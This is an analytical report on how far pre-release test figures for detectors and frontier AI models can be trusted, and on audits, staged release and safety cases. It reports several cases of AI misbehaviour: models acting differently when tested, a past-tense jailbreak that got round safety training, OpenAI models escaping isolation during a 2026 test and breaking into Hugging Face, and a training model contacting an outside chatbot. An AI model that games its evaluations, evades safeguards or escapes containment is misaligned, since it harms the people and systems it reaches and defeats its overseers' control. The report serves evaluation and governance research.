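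## How far does the comparison between detectors and frontier AI hold?

Vendors' accuracy figures have often overstated what their detectors can do, which is a good reason to ask how a developer tested a frontier model. But this record cannot show how much to discount the developer's result, or even which way the result is likely to be wrong, because a test for dangerous abilities may understate what a model can do.

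The inference from detectors to frontier AI can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accuracy figures for detectors have often been a poor guide to what auditors found in use.
2. The causes lay mostly in how vendors tested detectors and reported the results, and not in anything peculiar to microphones, cameras or fraud scores.
3. Developers test frontier models under similar conditions.
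4. Frontier models do not differ from detectors in ways that make their tests much more trustworthy.
5. Therefore, a good result before release is, on its own, weak evidence of how a frontier model will behave in use.

The audits support only a weaker version of the claim that vendors' figures are a poor guide, namely that published figures often don't measure what buyers need to know. The largest gaps between vendors' and auditors' figures arose because the two measured different things, and some vendors' figures held up, including those for Epic's second sepsis model. Auditors also tend to look where someone already suspects a problem, so the audited cases cannot show what share of all vendors' figures is misleading.

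The claim about causes is stronger, because most of the causes were not specific to the equipment. Counting every unresolved case as a success, as SoundThinking does, would inflate the reported accuracy of almost any product. Some causes, such as poor light for a camera, were specific to the equipment.

### Who has made the argument, and who resists it

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven systems. Their examples include Michigan's false fraud accusations, a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match, and moderation tools that flag safe posts. They concluded that many deployed systems do not work. They called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature" and argued that anyone who worries AI will work too well must first assume "that it works at all".

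The detectors' record bears on how far to trust tests, but not on how capable AI can become. Inferring limits on AI's capabilities from that record has not held up. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. Michigan's fraud system was never evidence about whether a language model could do this.

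Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) proposed a government testbed for language models similar to NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. It credited the facial recognition test with showing that testbeds can improve safety and encourage competition. But a testbed could rank language models well and still predict little about how they perform in use, as with Corsight's NIST results.

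The main argument against the comparison is that "AI" covers very different technologies. In *AI Snake Oil*, a Princeton University interview with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan calls generative AI, such as ChatGPT, and the predictive AI behind credit scores "two very, very different technologies". The two men compare using "AI" for generative AI, predictive AI and image recognition to using "vehicle" for bikes, cars and spaceships.

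The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, reaches a conclusion close to the one above without relying on detectors, so that conclusion could be true even if the comparison with detectors fails. The report attributes the gap between evaluation and use to three limitations. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, scores do not reliably predict behavior in use, and no set of tests can cover every way a model might fail. In one study cited in the report, models that researchers had trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

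### What the tests have in common

Frontier developers, like many detector vendors, run or commission many of the tests of their own systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts, warns that companies can choose which evaluations to use and can train models on the test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent audits of frontier developers, drawing on industries with longer experience of outside checks.

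Test inputs also differ from real ones. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that people may use a model very differently from the testers, and the model may then fail in unexpected ways. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most assessments also examine a model in isolation, although people increasingly use models in complex settings alongside other software and models.

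In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much the choice of inputs matters when predicting whether a type of misbehavior will become more or less common with a new model. One method used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other had the new model continue a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. For types of misbehavior whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the first method predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time and the second 92 percent.

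Frontier models also change after testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report warns that even small changes to an application built on a model can alter its behavior unpredictably, and that further training by a customer can override safety features. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that variation.

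Misses are hard to find in both fields. Someone who gets dangerous help from a model has no more reason to report it than someone who fires a gun that no sensor detects. But frontier developers can check for misses more easily, because a chat service can store conversations and search them later, while a missed gunshot usually leaves no recording. Williams and colleagues, for example, used another model to search about 1.3 million conversations for 20 types of misbehavior.

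Outsiders do not have this advantage. The OpenAI team's predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 when it used recent private data, and by 2.44 when it repeated them using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Even the private data left out business customers and anyone who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

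A gunshot detector has one task, and a gun either fired or did not, even if nobody can find out which. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering judges a system in its context of use, such as the roads and speed limits for a self-driving car. Work on frontier AI usually considers dangers that go beyond any one application. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that without defined operating conditions, a general model has so many possible uses that evaluating its risk becomes "intractable".

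The right answer may also depend on facts that neither the model nor the tester can see. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which may read like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page it links to, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model should have refused to write it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, objects that some safety measures do belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow a few exceptions, such as reproducing copyrighted text.

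This difference is one of degree, because detectors for hate speech, benefit fraud and sepsis also lacked an agreed standard for what counted as a correct answer. If anything, the difference makes frontier tests harder to trust.

A more important difference is that tests for dangerous abilities are meant to find the most a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that they can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded with a more skilled tester or a larger budget. Kapoor and colleagues note that a capable agent can fail a benchmark because a website requires it to prove it is human. Thorough attempts are also expensive. An experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, which translates code for a computer to run, cost about $20,000.

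Ordinary benchmarks can still overstate ability, because developers can train for any task that testers specify precisely. But developers have little reason to train a model to score highly on a test of how dangerous it is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers also have little reason to search hard for ways to misuse the model, since they may find a danger they cannot fix. Understating a model's danger is the opposite error from overstating a detector's accuracy, but both make a product easier to sell.

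Fraudsters change their behavior to avoid a detector, which a gunshot cannot do. With a language model, the system being tested may itself behave differently because of the test, and some models do. Other products have done this too. Yeung and Li recall in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* that Volkswagen installed software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

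Such a response can arise without anyone designing it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a simulation in which a researcher tried to remove digital organisms that copied themselves too fast. The researcher measured how fast they copied themselves in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves there, so more trials would only have made the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

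Some feared harms are also too rare or too grave to measure after release. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which Kasirzadeh analyzes, was meant to prevent catastrophes such as thousands of deaths. New York's auditors could check hundreds of gunshot alerts from a single month, but by the Rule of 30, measuring the rate of such catastrophes would require at least 30 of them. Korzekwa notes that an advanced AI could also cause harm during development, before any release for auditors to study. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean choosing measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

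### Rare failures at a billion uses a day

Even an ordinary failure can be too rare to find in a test and still happen often. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 3/*n* rule allows a true failure rate of up to 1 in 3,333. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives a simple formula for what that means in use:

expected failures = number of uses × failure rate

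At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 3,333 would produce about 300,000 failures daily. The test cannot rule out either that number or zero.

| Independent tests, all passed | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 30 |
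| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 percent, yet it would happen about 100 times a day in a system that handles a billion conversations daily. Before checking GPT-5.4's behavior in use, the team predicted that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of ChatGPT traffic. The prediction held, but a behavior just below that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

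How much these numbers matter depends on what counts as a failure. The stress-testing paper compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with one that also counts any other failure to refuse and a still broader one that includes gibberish. At 300,000 failures a day, garbled replies would be a nuisance, but usable instructions for a weapon would be far more serious.

The limits in the table also hold only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are of a kind that no tester thought to include, and the model fails on 1 in 100 of them. Those requests would produce 100,000 failures in a billion uses, and running more tests of the old kinds would not reveal the problem. A test with unusually difficult prompts can instead make everyday failures look more common than they are.

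People who want a model to misbehave also choose their requests deliberately, trying different wordings until one works and then sharing it. Bengio and colleagues report that putting a harmful request in the past tense got around some models' safety training. A very rare failure could therefore become common within a week.

The independence of the tests is also doubtful. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, because a design flaw keeps causing the same failure until someone fixes it. Language models' errors also cluster on particular questions. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. The results would then be compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 percent, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

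*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that partly avoids the need for enormous tests. The researchers estimate the probability that each test query will produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extend the trend to larger numbers. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Starting from 10,000 tests, that would cover 10 million queries, or about 1 percent of a day's use at a billion queries a day. The method still depends on test queries that resemble real ones.

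### The case against the comparison

A skeptic can argue that we can infer almost nothing about frontier AI from the detector record. The technologies have little in common, and the largest gaps between vendors' claims and field audits came from comparing unlike figures, which a careful reader can avoid. Researchers can also now check predictions about frontier models directly. Across 60 comparisons covering three GPT-5-series models, Williams and colleagues found a strong correlation between predicted and actual rates of misbehavior (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

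Detectors cannot show how large the errors in frontier tests will be. But the inference requires only that people test detectors and language models under similar conditions, not that the two work alike, and direct evidence suggests that test conditions matter. In the same OpenAI study, researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off browser calculations as searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, which resemble the differences between the laboratory's sunny video and the footage from Essex's street cameras. Overall, their predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

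OpenAI learned the size of these errors by measuring the same behaviors again after release, as field auditors do with detectors. This works for behavior that happens often enough to measure. Neither the record on detectors nor OpenAI's simulations can show how wrong a reassuring test might be about a disaster that must not happen even once.

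## What makes a figure from before deployment worth trusting?

A test result is worth trusting when a reader can tell exactly what it measures and the test could have turned out badly for the vendor. The conditions below follow from the failures that auditors found. Support is strongest for using independent auditors, which is backed by a randomized experiment, and weakest for contracts that penalize false alerts, which are backed only by an argument about incentives.

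### Details to publish with the figure

An accuracy figure should be reported with the quantity measured (such as recall or precision), the threshold, the people or items tested, and the software version. Essex and Kent police both took a threshold of 0.6 from a test of another company's algorithm. They would have been less likely to do so if the threshold had always appeared with the software's name.

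The students' separate results for academic and general writing let the FTC show that Workado's advertised figure applied only to academic writing.

Even a fully described test may not suit a particular buyer. The College of Policing calls NIST's benchmarks a good starting point, but makes each police force responsible for understanding how they relate to its own system. It also asks forces to record recognition time, the average delay between a wanted person passing the camera and the alert. An alert that comes after the person has left the street still counts as correct in both recall and precision.

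### Looking for misses

Testers can find misses most directly by using known targets, as the Cambridge researchers did with actors in Chelmsford.

A test can also include items known to be harmless. Matthews and colleagues point out that researchers published a set of recordings of plastic bags popping in 2021, which testers could use to see how often a gunshot detector raises a false alert.

Testing a detector on known targets reveals little about kinds of target that the testers did not think of. Checking a random sample of cases that raised no alert can reveal such targets. With about 940 labeled comments, Wei and colleagues could estimate how many toxic ones their ten-word filter had missed.

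Sampling works only if someone can later establish what each case was. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing ground truth among the obstacles to monitoring AI in use. A bang in the street leaves at most a recording, so auditors of gunshot detectors depend heavily on tests with known targets.

### Who does the testing

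The strongest evidence for independent testing comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

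For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of their reports, and in the second year the auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each change helped. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than rechecking a gunshot alert, because the chimney is still there the next day.

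Matthews and colleagues describe a software testing standard, IEEE 1012, that divides independence into three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the testers did not help develop the system and use their own tools.
- Managerial independence means that they choose what to test and can report the results without the developer's approval.
- Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget.

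Edgeworth's audit of ShotSpotter was weak on two of the three kinds of independence, because SoundThinking paid for it and Edgeworth relied on error counts that the company's staff had compiled. The Cambridge researchers ran their own trial in Essex, but the police force published their report months later. Matthews and colleagues argue that ShotSpotter needs rigorous testing under this standard because it sends armed officers to a scene. The standard generally calls for all three kinds of independence when a system's failure could cost lives.

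### Testing again after an update

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did poorly in tests, but later tests found the second version much better. Old results should therefore expire, and retesting can help vendors as well as their customers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit finding come with the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. It also proposes combining occasional thorough reviews with extra reviews after major changes and automated checks in between, since nobody could repeat a full audit for every small update.

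The National Physical Laboratory could test each new version of a face matcher on its existing video of 401 volunteers, which would take less work than a new live trial. This would only work if the vendor hadn't trained the software on that video. Otherwise the score could rise without the software getting any better on the street. New cameras would still need a live trial.

### Penalties for both kinds of error

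New York's contract with ShotSpotter penalizes misses but not false alerts, so the company has a reason to publish doubtful sounds. The table shows three possible penalty schemes applied to the loud-bangs detector's thresholds.

| Threshold | Misses | False alerts | $1,000 per miss | $1,000 per miss, $10 per false alert | $1,000 per miss, $100 per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1,980 | $1,000 | $20,800 | $199,000 |
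| Middle | 5 | 495 | $5,000 | $9,950 | $54,500 |
| High | 20 | 99 | $20,000 | $20,990 | $29,900 |
| No alerts at all | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A vendor that wants to pay as little as possible would choose the low threshold under the first scheme, the middle one under the second and the high one under the third. The city can therefore set the two penalties to steer the vendor toward the balance of errors the city prefers.

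New York's experience shows the problem but not whether this solution would work. The city would have to find the gunshots the system missed, probably by firing test shots, and the contract would have to specify who decides what caused an unresolved alert. Otherwise the city and the vendor would argue over each bill as they now argue over the 97 percent figure.

### A model accuracy statement

The following statement describes an imaginary gunshot detector after a year of trial use in one district, before a city decides whether to install it everywhere.

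| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Software version 4.2, alert threshold 0.70, including human reviewers |
| Recall | 88 percent: 264 of 300 test shots, each fired at a different, randomly chosen outdoor place (95 percent margin of error: 84 to 91 percent) |
| False positive rate for firecrackers | 4 percent: 12 of 300 test firecrackers (margin: 2 to 7 percent) |
| Precision | 45 to 75 percent: of 1,000 alerts, 450 were gunfire, 250 were something else and 300 remain unresolved |
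| Sounds without an alert | Outside reviewers judged 3 of 3,000 randomly chosen recordings to be gunfire, which implies about 50 among all 50,000 (margin: 10 to 150) |
| Not tested | Indoor shots and guns with silencers |
| Testers | A university team on a fixed fee from the city, free to publish without anyone's approval |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at any change to the software, threshold or sensors |

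The vendor could truthfully summarize these results as "99 percent accurate", because the system misclassified between about 300 and 600 of the 51,000 sounds its sensors picked up, depending on how the unresolved alerts are counted. That percentage leaves out any shots the sensors never picked up.

A city council can work out from the full statement that police in the trial district answered between 250 and 550 false alerts in a year, and that about one outdoor gunshot in eight would bring no response. It can also see that the result may not hold in a district with taller buildings.

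### Standards and legal duties

Some of these conditions already appear in standards. ISO/IEC 19795, a series of international standards for testing biometric systems such as face matchers, distinguishes running an algorithm on stored data, putting volunteers through a complete system, and studying a system in real use. NIST's face recognition benchmark is a test on stored data, while the Chelmsford trial was much closer to real use. The standards cover how to test and report, but do not set a passing grade or require anyone to test.

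Practice is less settled for AI systems already in use. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. Workshop participants said there were no agreed standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. They also asked whether anyone had recorded a system's performance at the start, since without that baseline nobody can tell whether it has declined. The NIST report lists these problems and the repeated calls for guidance on field studies but does not provide that guidance.

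The EU's AI Act goes further by making disclosure a legal duty. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in policing and welfare, will have to state each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions, monitor the system after sale, and report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

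Like the Digital Services Act, the Act has the weakness of giving providers a good deal of choice over which accuracy measure to declare. A high-risk system must also pass an assessment before sale, but for most of the uses on the Act's list, including decisions about welfare benefits, providers can do this assessment themselves, although Fortune (2026) describes it as external.

Separate rules in the Act cover the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet those rules. The framework applies to models the company has released. It also applies "in some cases" to models that only OpenAI's staff use, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

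### Staged release and safety cases

A developer can limit the harm from a mistaken test by releasing a model gradually. A failure that occurs once in a million uses may never appear while only staff use the model, and staff may not use it as the public does. The failure would probably occur about ten times in the first 10 million public uses, so a developer who looks for failures has a chance to fix it before use grows to a billion times a day.

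OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which are described in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, the model stays in an environment cut off from the internet. Staff then use it for real work, and it can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The last stage is public release. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

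AI models can cause harm during the research stage. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible, so that model would never have undergone a test scheduled just before release.

OpenAI also publishes a figure for its emergency controls, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. That figure leaves out the time people need to decide. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work.

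Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard.

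A written argument helps because outsiders can check each step, as a journalist did with the 0.6 threshold in Essex Police's equality assessment. But by then the force had already deployed the system. A safety case therefore needs a critical reader before the decision to deploy, preferably one who does not work for the developer.

### Incident reports

Reports of failures after deployment can show what earlier tests missed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree about publishing it, an internal safety group decides.

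Incident reports cannot establish an error rate, because a company that searches carefully will find more incidents than one that does not look. Comparing companies is even harder. Rao and colleagues found that no central body collects reports, each public database has its own criteria, and entries depend heavily on news coverage. Workshop participants also pointed out that companies have little incentive to report their own failures.

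### Outside evaluators and independent audits

Some developers now let outsiders examine models and records that the public cannot see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR plans to repeat this periodically instead of waiting for releases, which would help with models that stay inside a company. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so it lacked full managerial independence. Its review of Anthropic had the same limitation.

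OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its systems from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

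OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Still, an auditor who can question only approved people is less likely to hear about a problem the company has overlooked or would rather not discuss.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. A fixed deadline would keep the company from using the delay to hold back an embarrassing result.

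*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes a fuller system with four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. It recommends level 2, with deeper access and a review of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

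Several contributors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the idea. But the paper also acknowledges how auditing can fail, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. That danger is hard to avoid when there are only a few frontier developers. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would reduce it. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval.

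Industry partly accepts the case for outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents frontier developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

### Cost, secrecy, privacy and delay

Thorough testing costs money, and participants in NIST's workshops said that some organizations may skip monitoring for that reason. Some of the most useful checks cost little, such as labeling 940 comments in under two hours, but a small city might be unable to afford firing test shots at 300 places. Cities that buy the same detector could share the cost of a trial, though each would still need some local tests. A frontier developer that pays for audits may be at a disadvantage to rivals that do not, which is an argument for requiring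 audits of all frontier developers.

Vendors also worry about trade secrets. A trial with known targets does not have to reveal any, because the testers only need to see which targets raise an alert. Auditors of frontier models need more access, but companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would protect the secrets, but the public would have to rely on the auditors' judgment about evidence it cannot see.

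Privacy is harder to protect when auditors look for cases the system missed. Checking a random sample of benefit claims means investigating people nobody suspects, and a chat service's records may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent. Using volunteers solves this problem in facial recognition trials. Amsterdam reduced it for welfare by reinvestigating old applications with no consequences for the applicants. Neither method removes the problem for private conversations, so the developer may have to search them itself and let an auditor check the procedure.

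Testing can also delay something useful. One workshop participant complained that approval can take months even for a field study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. If a sepsis detector works, patients may die during the wait. But a hospital can run a detector silently, as nine in Massachusetts did, and compare its scores with what happened to patients while care continues as before. Without such a test, a detector can spread before its faults are known. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first model by the time the Michigan results appeared, three years after its release. Amsterdam found the faults in its Smart Check model during a pilot, before any permanent adoption.
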